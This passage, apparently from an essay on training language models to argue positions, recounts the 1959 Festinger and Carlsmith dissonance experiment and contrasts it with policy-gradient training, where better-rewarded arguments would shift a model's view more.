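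Another explanation is dissonance: people change their minds to relieve the discomfort of having argued against what they believe. In a 1959 experiment included in the review by Schwardmann and colleagues, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid $1 then rated the task 1.8 points higher than an unpaid comparison group did, while people paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. This is usually interpreted to mean that $20 was reason enough to lie, so those people had less need to believe what they had said. Policy-gradient training has no such mechanism. A larger advantage strengthens the update, so if defending a side changes a model's own view at all, a better-rewarded argument should change it more.
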